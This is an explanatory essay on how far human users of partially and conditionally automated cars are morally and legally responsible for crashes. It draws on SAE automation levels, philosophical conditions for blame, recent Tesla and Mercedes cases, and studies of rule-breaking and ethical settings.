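# The Responsibility of Human Users for What Automated Cars Do

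## What users of automated cars do, and what it means to be responsible

An automated car can steer and control its speed for long stretches while a person, the *user*, sits in the driver's seat. The user may be driving, supervising the car or only riding in it, but in most automated cars on sale, he or she still has to watch the road the whole time. When an automated car injures or kills someone, it is rarely obvious how much the user contributed, since the software may have set the speed, the lane and the moment of braking. Philosophers, psychologists, crash investigators and lawmakers have all dealt with the user's responsibility, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsibility".

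On 19 April 2024, in Maltby, Washington, a Tesla Model S ran into a motorcycle and killed its 28-year-old rider. The man at the wheel told first responders that the car was on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that it had "lurched forward as it accelerated". According to Fox Business' *Tesla driver using autopilot mode charged with vehicular homicide* (2024), he admitted to one drink but passed the field and blood tests. He had been using his phone, and detectives gave distracted driving as the cause. He was charged with vehicular homicide. If his account is right, the car accelerated and he failed to stop it. How serious that failure was depends first on what he was supposed to do while Autopilot was on.

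### The user's task at each level of automation

The usual scale for driving automation is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Its six levels involve four tasks for the user.

| SAE level | What the system does | The user's task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Gives momentary help, or handles either steering or speed | Driving |
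| 2 (*partial automation*) | Handles steering and speed together | Supervising: watching at all times and correcting |
| 3 (*conditional automation*) | Does all the driving within set limits | Standing by: taking over on request |
| 4 and 5 | Does all the driving, in limited areas (4) or everywhere (5) | Riding |

Autopilot is partial automation, so the Maltby driver's task was to supervise. A user with this task is a *driver in the loop*, someone who has to watch the automation and correct it or take over. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), this user is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", although in everyday speech we might say that they are letting the car drive. The user's task changes at Level 3, where the system handles every part of the driving while the user remains available to take over, according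 to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator.

A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so a user's task can change during a trip, and the user has to notice when it does. This can be hard even when the level stays the same. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a reporter's test of a Level 2 feature that allows hands-free driving on some highways. The hands on a small symbol turned from green to gray to signal that the driver could let go of the wheel, but the reporter struggled to see the symbol in bright sun.

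Mistakes about the level also lead to mistakes about blame. One teaching text, *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"*, assigns the user of a Level 3 car more responsibility than the user of a Level 4 car because the Level 3 user should have been paying attention. But a Level 3 user does not have to watch the road, so inattention is not a reason to assign that user more responsibility unless the car had requested a takeover (the transfer of control from car to user, which users can also start themselves).

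In practice, most users of automated cars supervise them. The only Level 3 system open to US drivers was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. According to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, it worked only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company is now prioritizing a better Level 2 system and plans to skip to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* disputes that Mercedes will skip Level 3, since the company has also announced work on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, without giving a date. Either way, for some years the person whose responsibility is in question will usually be a supervisor. Robotaxis already carry passengers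 at Level 4, but with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility". Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, lists them briefly as "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault".

For Porter and colleagues, *causal responsibility* ("your doing") means only being *a* cause of an outcome. They suggest testing whether the person's conduct was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By the Maltby driver's account, the car sped up, a motorcycle was in front of it and nobody braked, and those conditions together were enough for a collision. If braking could still have worked, the other conditions would not have been enough without his failure to brake, so he passes the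 test. The software also passes, as does the motorcyclist simply by having been there, so causal responsibility settles very little about blame.

*Role responsibility* ("your job") covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on. This person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Whether the role is fair is a separate question. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the abilities and support the person has, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable role is having a human take over an automated car instantaneously, which they call unrealistic.

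*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. A 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, involves both kinds. A Tesla that had been in Full Self-Driving mode (FSD, a more capable system than Autopilot that also needs supervision) crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver faces a criminal charge of manslaughter, and the woman's family has brought a civil suit accusing him of negligence and Tesla of defective design, according to Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash*. Liability does not always require fault. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?* that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The standard case is an employer who has to pay for a crash that a delivery driver caused.

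*Blameworthiness* ("your fault") is the state of deserving blame, and most of the moral argument about automated cars concerns it. It is easy to confuse with having to explain oneself. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a philosophy paper on criminal law, illustrates the difference with an ordinary car. If I drive into your parked car, you can expect an explanation from me at once, but you cannot yet blame me, because I may have swerved to miss a small boy, or my steering may have failed although I look after the car well. If I swerved to miss a snail, or never had the steering checked, my explanation does not excuse me and you can blame me. Similarly, a user whose automated car has just hit someone owes an explanation, which may turn out to excuse him or her completely.

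### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blameworthiness, and an excuse is complete if it shows that either was not met. Porter and colleagues state the *control condition* as requiring that the person could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome. The *knowledge condition* requires that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They add that blame in the full sense, with resentment and demands for an apology, also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

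The control condition can fail even for a user who was supervising perfectly. On 22 October 2026 a Tesla hit a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, at about 2:30 in the morning. Dashcam footage shows the car braking and swerving left before its right front side struck him, according to UA.News' *Tesla in FSD mode fatally hits 71-year-old pedestrian in California*. The Geek's *Tesla с включённым «автопилотом» насмерть сбила 71-летнего мужчину в США* puts the speed at about 110 km/h and notes that it was the driver who said that FSD was on. If no human could have done better than brake and swerve, the driver had no control over the collision in the sense that matters for blame. After another crash on the same highway a week earlier, police had reminded drivers that FSD does not relieve them of responsibility for operating the car safely. That is a statement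 about the driver's role and legal duties. It leaves open whether this driver deserves blame for this death. (Police also believe that at least one more vehicle hit the man afterwards, so even the causal question is unsettled.)

The knowledge condition is hard to apply to users of automated cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a blameworthy person may need to be aware of: the action itself, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. For these users, most of the difficulty is with consequences. Some philosophers require a belief about the specific kind of harm that followed, so the Maltby driver would have had to realise that his car might accelerate into a motorcycle. Others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. This choice matters because users can seldom predict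 the particular mistake that software will make, though most can work out that a car nobody is watching is dangerous. The condition usually appears in the more lenient form of reasonable foreseeability, which makes what users have read relevant. Fox Business quotes Tesla's release notes for FSD, in which Tesla promised that the system could drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and also urged drivers to "remain attentive".

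People can be at fault for their own ignorance. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a gym employee who throws away an instruction booklet unread and later presses a button that starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it. He did not know what the button did, but he may be to blame for her injuries because he threw the booklet away without reading it. A user who ignores the car's manual and then misjudges what the car can do is in much the same position, as is a user who picks up a phone and then fails to see a motorcycle. The earlier wrong choice that explains the later failure is called *prior fault*.

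Some philosophers object to extending blame backwards like this. They argue that the earlier choice must meet the knowledge condition too, so the employee is to blame only if he knew, as he threw the booklet away, that doing so was wrong and might leave him dangerously ignorant. Few people who skip a manual think this, so on this view most of them would escape blame. Critics reply with the example of a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy, although the danger never crossed her mind. Critics add that people could otherwise avoid blame just by not thinking about what they do.

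the critics' answer the better one, since the stricter view would reward the user who gives the system the least thought.

### Three points at which a user contributes

A user who deserves blame may have only *contributory responsibility*, which is a share of the responsibility for an outcome that others, such as the manufacturer, also helped to cause. Responsibility can be shared this way because someone can be causally responsible while being only one cause among several, and because fault comes in degrees. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety driver had been negligent, but Porter and colleagues also count Uber's failure to build in enough safeguards among the contributions. Only the driver was held criminally liable. Critics see this as part of a pattern in which the nearest human becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral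 crumple zone*, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

A user's share of the responsibility can arise before the trip, while supervising the car, or in the last seconds before a possible collision. The Engadget reporter's drive in the Mercedes included all three. The reporter chose a speed, and the car changed lanes, at times aggressively, to maintain it. The reporter kept watching and grabbed the wheel when the car failed to detect a vehicle coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into its path.

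**Before the trip**, the user buys the car, maintains it, chooses its settings and switches the system on. Switching on belongs here even when it happens on the road, because the user does it before there is any danger. Users have the most control at this stage, because nothing forces their choices and they have time to think, but they can foresee the least. Someone who sets a high speed knows that the car will overtake more, but not when, or whom it will endanger. Blame for poor maintenance is the most familiar example from this stage, and it long predates automation.

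A user who is supervising an automated car mostly contributes to a crash by failing to act. The Maltby driver was on his phone, and the driver in the earlier Interstate 80 crash said he had fallen asleep with FSD on. The danger of looking away is easy to foresee, but people have less control over their attention than they might think. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the shift from active driving to passive monitoring leaves people with too little to do, which lowers vigilance and slows reactions. Users therefore become less able to supervise the car, even though they are still expected to do so.

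**In the last seconds**, the user takes over or fails to. A Level 3 car should request the takeover, but a Level 2 car may give no warning. In a driving simulator study by George and colleagues, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist without any alert, and only the driver's steering could prevent the crash. The researchers had told their 24 participants beforehand that the system might fail, a possibility many real users don't have in mind at the moment of danger. A user can also contribute to a crash by acting. In the Katy case, the sheriff's office alleges that the driver overrode FSD by stepping on the accelerator, and a Tesla executive has said that the driver pressed it all the way down. If that is true, the driver caused the fatal acceleration, and the case is much closer to an ordinary crash.

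Usually the matter is less simple, because the user and the car did different things. For example, the user may have set a speed while the car picked the gap, or looked at a phone while the car accelerated. Porter and colleagues put an asterisk after "decision" when they mean a machine's output, because a machine cannot choose to act otherwise and so cannot deserve blame for what it does. Traffic rules settle some of these outputs in advance but leave others open, such as how much room to give a cyclist. Which of the user's contributions, if any, can make the user blameworthy for a decision that the car made?

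## Driving decisions that traffic rules leave open

Traffic rules require drivers to stop at a red light, but don't specify how slowly to pass a parked bus that might be hiding a child. An *open decision* is a driving choice that the rules don't settle, because they don't address it, leave it to discretion or conflict with each other. Someone other than the lawmaker has to make that choice. In an automated car, this could be the manufacturer, the user or both.

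Most open decisions are matters of *everyday discretion*. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car nearing a pedestrian crossing with a blocked view. Slowing down protects anyone who might step out but holds up traffic. Sometimes the law explicitly leaves such choices to the driver. The Uniform Vehicle Code, on which US states base their traffic laws, requires a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent". *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers have to turn this phrase into a number. They also have to choose how much room a car leaves when it passes a cyclist. Even where the law sets a minimum, they have to decide how much to add.

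In *justified rule-breaking*, a driver has a good reason to break a clear rule. For example, a driver might cross a solid line to get past an obstacle. Some traffic codes allow this, and under those codes the driver breaks no rule and only has to judge whether crossing is safe, which is everyday discretion.

In cases of *unavoidable harm*, every available action will hurt someone, and the decision is about who gets hurt. These cases are the rarest kind of open decision and the kind philosophers have discussed most.

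### One answer for a whole fleet

A human driver makes an open decision when it comes up and may decide differently the next day, whereas a manufacturer has to decide beforehand for every car that runs the software. Suppose that 100,000 cars each pass a cyclist beside a parked vehicle once a week. A single clearance setting then applies to 5.2 million passes a year. A driver who leaves 20 cm too little on one occasion will probably not hurt anyone, but if the manufacturer makes the same mistake, some cyclists will almost certainly get hurt. Every car in the fleet passes cyclists in the same way even if the software learned to drive from examples and nobody typed in a clearance.

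Manufacturers also cannot rely on the tolerance shown to human drivers. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that people regularly commit small breaches that nobody sees or prosecutes. An automated car records its speed and position, so every breach is recorded too. A manufacturer that wants its cars to drive slightly over the speed limit, as most people do, has to make that a policy.

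The manufacturer has months to think about this policy, can test it in simulation and can collect data on the results. In terms of control and foresight, it is much better placed to answer for a decision the traffic rules leave open than someone who meets the situation at 50 km/h. But this doesn't settle what the policy should be.

### Good reasons to break a rule

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, twelve from universities and six from industry, most of them in the Netherlands, the US or the UK. They first asked what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The answers fell into 13 categories, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, comfort, saving time, local custom and emissions.

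The specialists then watched a video of an automated car taking its user to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the oncoming lane is empty. The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Five expected the user to take control and overtake manually. In that case the car has obeyed the law, and the decision to break it is entirely the user's.

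Some of the specialists also volunteered views on what the car *should* do, although the researchers had asked for predictions. Only one, an expert on the legal aspects of automated vehicles, wanted it to stay behind the cyclist. Six others wanted it to cross the line, because a long queue creates risks and a car close behind can make a cyclist nervous. The paper elsewhere lists one of these six as an advocate of strict rule-following.

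From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines:

1. Safety always comes first.
2. Where strict obedience to the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, provided that it stays fully safe.
3. Obeying the law remains the default, and departures from it need a justification and tight limits.

The first guideline is less decisive than it appears. One specialist cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, and another cited it as a reason to overtake. A third said that a car that accepted no risk might never move.

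Reed and colleagues also want automated cars to break rules for the sake of safety, and consider two examples, speeding and mounting the kerb. They draw on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had 178 respondents, including carmakers, police forces and private individuals. Some respondents would never let an automated car speed. Others would allow it briefly, for instance to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives, but not just because the user asked. One proposal was a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. Most respondents accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving.

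Some respondents wanted the user to take over and mount the kerb, since a person could weigh the risks and would be responsible for breaking the rule. Reed and colleagues point out that the car would first have to recognise the situation and then hand over control safely. The proposal would also make the user responsible when the choice is hardest.

Their own proposal is an *ethical goal function*, a formula that scores each action open to the car so that it can take the highest-scoring one. Governments would set the formula after consulting the public and revise it as crashes revealed its faults. Manufacturers could still make their cars drive more comfortably or more sportily within its limits, but users could not change it. Voters could then remove the people who make the decisions that traffic rules leave open. But governments would have to decide how much weight the formula gives to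 traffic flow relative to pedestrians' safety on the pavement, and the respondents disagreed on that kind of question.

D'Amato and colleagues think that US law already contains most of the answers. Under the *necessity defence*, a driver may break a traffic rule to escape an imminent danger if there is no reasonable lawful way out and the breach does less harm than it prevents. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". From this and other parts of the law they derive the following principles:

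- The car owes a duty of care to each road user and may not breach it towards one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- The car may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or soften an imminent collision, if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it and the breach endangers nobody else.
- Otherwise the car obeys every explicit rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

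Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of an automated car on a road with a double yellow line, and braking alone will not prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car should cross the line. If another car is coming, the automated car should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

Under these principles, the car in the video would stay behind the cyclist, since no collision is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience can slow traffic, but they think a developer who considers a rule pointless should take this up with the regulator. Here they disagree with the six specialists who would cross the line. The specialists may be right about a single driver on an empty road, but a manufacturer that programs 100,000 cars to cross solid lines has in effect changed the rule on its own authority, and should ask the regulator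 first.

### When every option hurts someone

The best-known case of unavoidable harm is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission to draw up guidelines for automated driving. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, several of which deal with dilemmas. The rules mainly concern cars at Levels 4 and 5.

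The Commission wants manufacturers to prevent dilemmas by building cars that drive defensively and anticipate trouble. If harm is unavoidable, the car should damage property or hurt animals rather than hurt people. The Commission admits that this rule can go wrong, because damage to property could cause an oil spill from a tanker or a power cut across a city. It adopted the rule anyway because a simple rule is feasible and prevents the most harm in most cases. It also forbids cars from ever choosing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

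The Commission does not think anyone can program a choice between one life and another that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but is not necessarily culpable. A court can examine the circumstances afterwards, but a programmer has to decide before they arise.

The rules on numbers are harder to follow. The Commission forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, yet it says that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reasons that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so programming that lowers the risk equally for every road user is beforehand in everyone's interest, including those who later get hurt. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. This reasoning does not imply that a car may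 steer into a bystander to save a group. The members did not agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them.

In one of the Commission's examples, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can either drive over the cliff, killing its user, or risk killing the children. A human driver would make this choice personally, but in an automated car a programmer has already made it. The Commission objects that even a correct choice would be somebody else's decision about the user's death. It does not think users have a duty to sacrifice themselves, but it also says that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. It does not explain how to satisfy both principles on the hillside.

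The Commission concludes that accountability shifts from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. That is plausible for the cars it mainly had in mind, which the user does not have to supervise. In a partially automated car, a person still has the task of correcting the software, so we have to ask what that person could have done.

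### A cyclist beside a parked van

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a parked van with a cyclist alongside. A solid line separates the car from the oncoming lane, which is empty. The car can wait behind the cyclist, cross the line and leave plenty of room, or stay in its lane and pass close. Both the specialists' guidelines and the principles of D'Amato and colleagues rule out a dangerously close pass. Under the guidelines, the car would probably cross the line, but under the principles it would wait unless the local code makes an exception for obstructions.

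The car begins to steer 30 m before it reaches the van. If it does not slow down, it covers that distance in 30 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 2.2 seconds. Until it starts to steer, the user has no sign of what it will do. The user may learn little even from the first movement of the wheel, because the car steers towards the line whether it is about to cross it or squeeze past the van.

A user who wants to stop short of the van has less time than that. Under hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 12 m to stop. That leaves 18 m, which the car covers in about 1.3 seconds. The user has that long to notice what the car is doing, decide that it is wrong and press the brake. Experiments have measured how long drivers need for this. At best, the user can veto the car's choice. To have more say, the user would have to decide something before the trip.

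### Settings for emergencies and settings for style

In 2017 the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" for this purpose. As Reed and colleagues describe it, occupants could choose between an altruistic mode that favours other people, an impartial mode that gives everyone equal weight and an egoistic mode that favours the passengers. Each mode would have its own insurance arrangements. The knob would resolve the Ethics Commission's worry about the hillside, since users who chose the altruistic mode would have made the decision about their own death. The egoistic mode is hard to reconcile with the Commission's other views, because it does not reduce risk equally for everyone and could sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk.

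Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan online. Respondents could choose a driverless car that always saves the most people, one that always saves its occupants, one that always saves pedestrians, or one that chooses at random between occupants and pedestrians. The most popular choice in the UK was the car that saves the most people, which 46 percent chose. In Japan, 57 percent preferred the car that saves pedestrians.

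These preferences changed a lot with the framing of the question:

| Share choosing the car that ... | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| saves occupants, with no mention of family | 23% | 16% |
| saves occupants, if a young relative is often a passenger | 57% | 40% |
| saves pedestrians, with no mention of family | 23% | 57% |
| saves pedestrians, if a young relative is often a pedestrian | 50% | 74% |

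The researchers also asked people how likely they were to buy a driverless car. When people knew only that such cars would need programming for collisions, 74 percent in the UK and 82 percent in Japan said they were likely to buy one. When they were asked to imagine that all cars had the same programming, the figures for even the most acceptable option were only 47 percent in the UK and 60 percent in Japan. Takaguchi and colleagues infer that more people would buy driverless cars if they could choose the setting, and that this would save more lives than imposing the setting that saves the most people in each crash. They call this the *utility paradox*.

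The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers described the options, and so raised the choice of whom to save, only after the first question. Some of the drop may be a reaction to thinking about that choice. The survey also did not directly ask how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. But the answers give a rough idea, since about 77 percent of the UK respondents and 79 percent of the Japanese respondents were willing to buy under at least one of the three settings. This makes the conclusion about sales fairly plausible, at least as far as stated intentions go, but it does not show that offering the choice is a good idea.

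The choices in cars on sale are more modest and concern driving style. Since late 2025, Tesla has offered a range of speed profiles for FSD, from Sloth to Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. A set speed can have a similar effect, as it did in the Mercedes that the Engadget reporter tried. These settings can affect the discretionary decisions that come up on every trip, though none of them concerns whom to save.

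D'Amato and colleagues suggest limiting such settings by distinguishing a zone around the car that matters for comfort from a smaller one needed for other people's safety. The comfort zone can suit the brand's driving style. The safety zone depends on the speed, the road surface and what others can reasonably expect, so a sportier mode should not shrink it. The Ethics Commission is more willing to allow risk. It counts an aggressive driving style among the unreasonable choices that people may make for themselves, and adds that "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." This is easier to accept for risks to the user than for risks to a cyclist.

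### Does choosing a setting make the user a co-author?

Suppose that the car approaching the van has a calm mode, which waits, and a brisk mode, which passes close. The user has chosen brisk, and the car hits the cyclist. In the last 1.3 seconds the user had very little control. But the user chose the mode without time pressure, and in calm mode the car would have waited. If the user also knew that brisk mode leaves cyclists less room, that choice meets both conditions for blame. The manufacturer designed the modes and the user picked one, so they made the decision together.

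Users whose settings contribute to a crash do not always deserve blame. Caution has risks too, and Reed and colleagues cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. If a car in calm mode waits behind the cyclist and another driver runs into it, the user's setting also contributed to that crash, but it was a sensible choice.

Takaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that owners who choose a setting might become morally responsible for deaths, and perhaps liable, much as if they had driven too fast. They still value people's ability to take responsibility for how they use AI. Reed and colleagues see this burden as a reason to reject the ethical knob, because a user might choose the egoistic mode and later learn that a pedestrian died because of it. They add that developers would still decide what the car does in each mode.

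This last point matters for driving styles too, because each mode combines many decisions. A user may want brisk merging on the motorway and plenty of room for cyclists in town, but the menu may not offer that combination. Choosing the brisk mode is then weak evidence of his or her attitude to cyclists. The specialists named 13 categories of reasons, and a switch with three or five positions cannot capture many of them. But a user who could easily have changed modes on leaving the motorway has less of an excuse.

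Users may also not know what they are choosing. Someone who selects "brisk" can't tell from the name whether the car will leave a cyclist 1.5 m or 0.8 m. If blame requires foreseeing the specific kind of harm, a user who knew only the name of the mode is not to blame. If a general awareness of danger is enough, the user can be blamed, because they should have realised that a faster style leaves other people less margin. The survey gives some reason for leniency. Mentioning a young relative in the car moved about a third of the UK respondents' choices towards saving occupants, so what people pick may depend heavily on how the manufacturer words the menu.

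The cyclist also bears most of the risk, while the user saves a few seconds. This is a good argument against offering a mode that passes close, but it does not excuse the user who chooses it. Someone who knowingly endangers others to save time deserves more blame than someone who endangers only themselves. If the mode leaves less room than any careful driver would, the manufacturer deserves most of the blame, because it knew the clearance and sold the mode anyway. The more clearly the manufacturer explained the difference, the larger the user's share of the blame.

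Many users will never open the menu and will drive in the manufacturer's default mode. They have decided very little about how their car drives around cyclists. If they are to blame when it hits one, they must be to blame for something else, such as not braking in the 1.3 seconds they had.

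## The moral case for and against blaming the user for not intervening

People who blame a user for what an automated car did usually mean that the user should have braked or steered. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) asked when this is fair if the car can do all the driving at least as safely as the average person. They considered holding the user responsible partly because manufacturers might stop developing cars that would save lives if they had to pay for every crash.

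Their argument has six steps:

1. A duty to watch the road and intervene is legitimate as long as it prevents accidents.
2. It covers only dangers that the user could reasonably foresee and react to in time.
3. As cars improve, such dangers become rarer and harder to spot, and a point may come at which users typically cannot intervene effectively.
4. A state that blames a user for a death tells the public that his or her inattention caused it.
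5. If the user never had a real chance to prevent the death, this is false, and the state has wronged the user.
6. So once users typically cannot intervene effectively, the state may not blame them for failing to do so.

### When watching saves lives

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin imagine that automated cars reduce accidents by 15 percent and that a duty to intervene would lower the death rate by another 15. If human drivers would have killed 100 people, the automated cars would kill 85 on their own and about 70 with someone watching. They think users would then be morally obliged to watch. This duty would burden users, who could not take a nap, ride home drunk or send the car off to park itself, and blind people could not use the car at all. Users also sometimes override a system that was about to do the right thing. If these mistakes killed more people than interventions saved, the duty would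 no longer be justified.

These numbers describe users as a group, so they don't settle whether a particular user is to blame for a crash. In the example, 70 people die even though users have a duty to watch the road. Some of them might have lived if a user had paid attention, but others may have died in crashes that no user could have prevented. A government can therefore be right to require users to watch the road even when a court would be wrong to blame a particular user. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin allow for this, since they would also excuse a user who had no chance of preventing that particular accident.

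### 29,000 hours between accidents

To show how hard it would be to keep watch, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite a German statistic for 2005 to 2009, when cars had about one accident with injuries every 1.46 million km. At an assumed average speed of 50 km/h, that is one every 29,200 hours, or 80 years of driving for an hour a day. If automated cars had one such accident every 2 million km, the average would be one every 40,000 hours. They find it implausible that an idle person could stay focused for so long on something so rare, although they defer to experiments on attention to settle the question.

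The statistic measures injuries, not how often a user has to correct the car, which happens much more often in partially automated cars. In *Driving with the Machine*, Story (2022) describes a ride with a former student, Charlie, in a Tesla running a test version of FSD. The car stopped abruptly in intersections and accelerated hard into left turns. Charlie kept reporting its errors to Tesla and took the wheel whenever it did something egregious. A user who has to do this several times per trip gets practice and has good reason to keep watching, so the figure of 29,000 hours has little bearing on Charlie's case.

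But the problem starts long before cars drive as safely as people. If every mistake hurt someone, a car that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 km would cause 146 times as many injury accidents as the drivers in the German statistic, so it badly needs a supervisor. Yet the supervisor would wait 200 hours between mistakes, or more than six months at an hour a day. The duty to intervene would save the most lives in a car like this, but it is already hard to fulfil.

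### False blame as defamation

The fourth and fifth steps come from the philosophy of criminal law. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who argue that when the state convicts someone, it not only imposes a penalty but also tells that person and the public that he or she is a culpable wrongdoer. The state therefore has to get this right, and it commits "moral defamation" if it convicts someone who did nothing wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply this to negligence. Falsely calling someone a murderer is clearly defamatory, they say, but so is announcing that someone killed a person through inattention if attention would not have helped. They think it is especially bad when the state makes the announcement.

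The same objection applies to punishing users to keep others alert, because even if the threat worked, it would not make the punished users blameworthy for not intervening.

The argument does not protect users from every penalty. *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things* (2024), a chapter on criminal law and automated driving, describes a Dutch Tesla user who had to pay €230 for holding a phone while Autopilot was on. He argued that he was no longer the driver. On appeal he compared himself to a driving instructor, who may use a phone because the pupil is driving. The courts rejected both arguments. The penalty was not defamatory, since he had held a phone while he was, in the court's view, driving. If his car had killed someone, convicting him for the death would have required the further claim that he could have prevented it.

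The same chapter points out that a user constantly risks a criminal charge, even though she can take over only if she sees in time that something is going wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that a duty to intervene is best suited to a transitional period and becomes indefensible once users cannot carry it out.

### Blame for using the car at all

Even a user with no duty to intervene has chosen to use an automated car that may kill someone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider two ways of holding users responsible for this choice.

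In *Scenario A*, all users share the responsibility. None of them has done anything blameworthy, but they take part in a practice that imposes risks and costs on other people, so together they should pay for the damage. They could pay through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps with higher payments for people who travel further. This applies to accidents involving cars that their owners have kept up to date, maintained and not tampered with.

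In *Scenario B*, the blame falls on the person whose car crashes. Two neighbours might travel the same road in the same model with the same software, and if one of the cars kills a pedestrian, only the neighbour in that car is to blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin admit that this resembles the way we treat ordinary drivers. Most people have driven a little too fast, and we treat it as a small mistake unless somebody dies.

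Philosophers use the term *moral luck* for cases in which the blame someone deserves depends partly on things outside their control. Thomas Nagel, who thinks moral luck is real, discusses a driver who hits a child who has run into the road. If the driver was entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he was going 10 mph too fast and could otherwise have stopped, Nagel thinks he is greatly to blame, although he would have been only slightly to blame if no child had appeared. On this view, luck affects how much blame people deserve only if they have already done something wrong.

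Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is without fault. Even careful driving puts other people at risk, and many trips are unnecessary. If luck matters as soon as there is any fault, it matters for every driver, and the careful driver who hits the child is greatly to blame. Nagel and most other defenders of moral luck do not accept this conclusion. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think that right and wrong lie on a continuum, and that it is absurd for luck to count for nothing at one end and for a great deal just next to it. They therefore reject Scenario B and accept Scenario A.

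A defender of moral luck could avoid the sudden jump by letting luck count in proportion to the fault. The speeding driver would still deserve much more blame if the child died, while a driver whose only fault was an unnecessary trip would deserve very slightly more. But the user of a well-maintained automated car is hardly at fault, so bad luck could add very little blame in Scenario B.

He or she may even have made the safer choice. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that under certain plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car instead of riding in an automated one would become like driving drunk, and therefore wrong. In that case it would be strange to blame people for the risk of letting the car drive, when driving themselves would have been worse. (They could also have taken the train, but so could every other motorist.)

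### The user who looked away

Prior fault is a problem for Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument, which seems to excuse too many people. A user who looks up from a phone half a second before a collision cannot prevent it, but only because he or she was looking at the phone.

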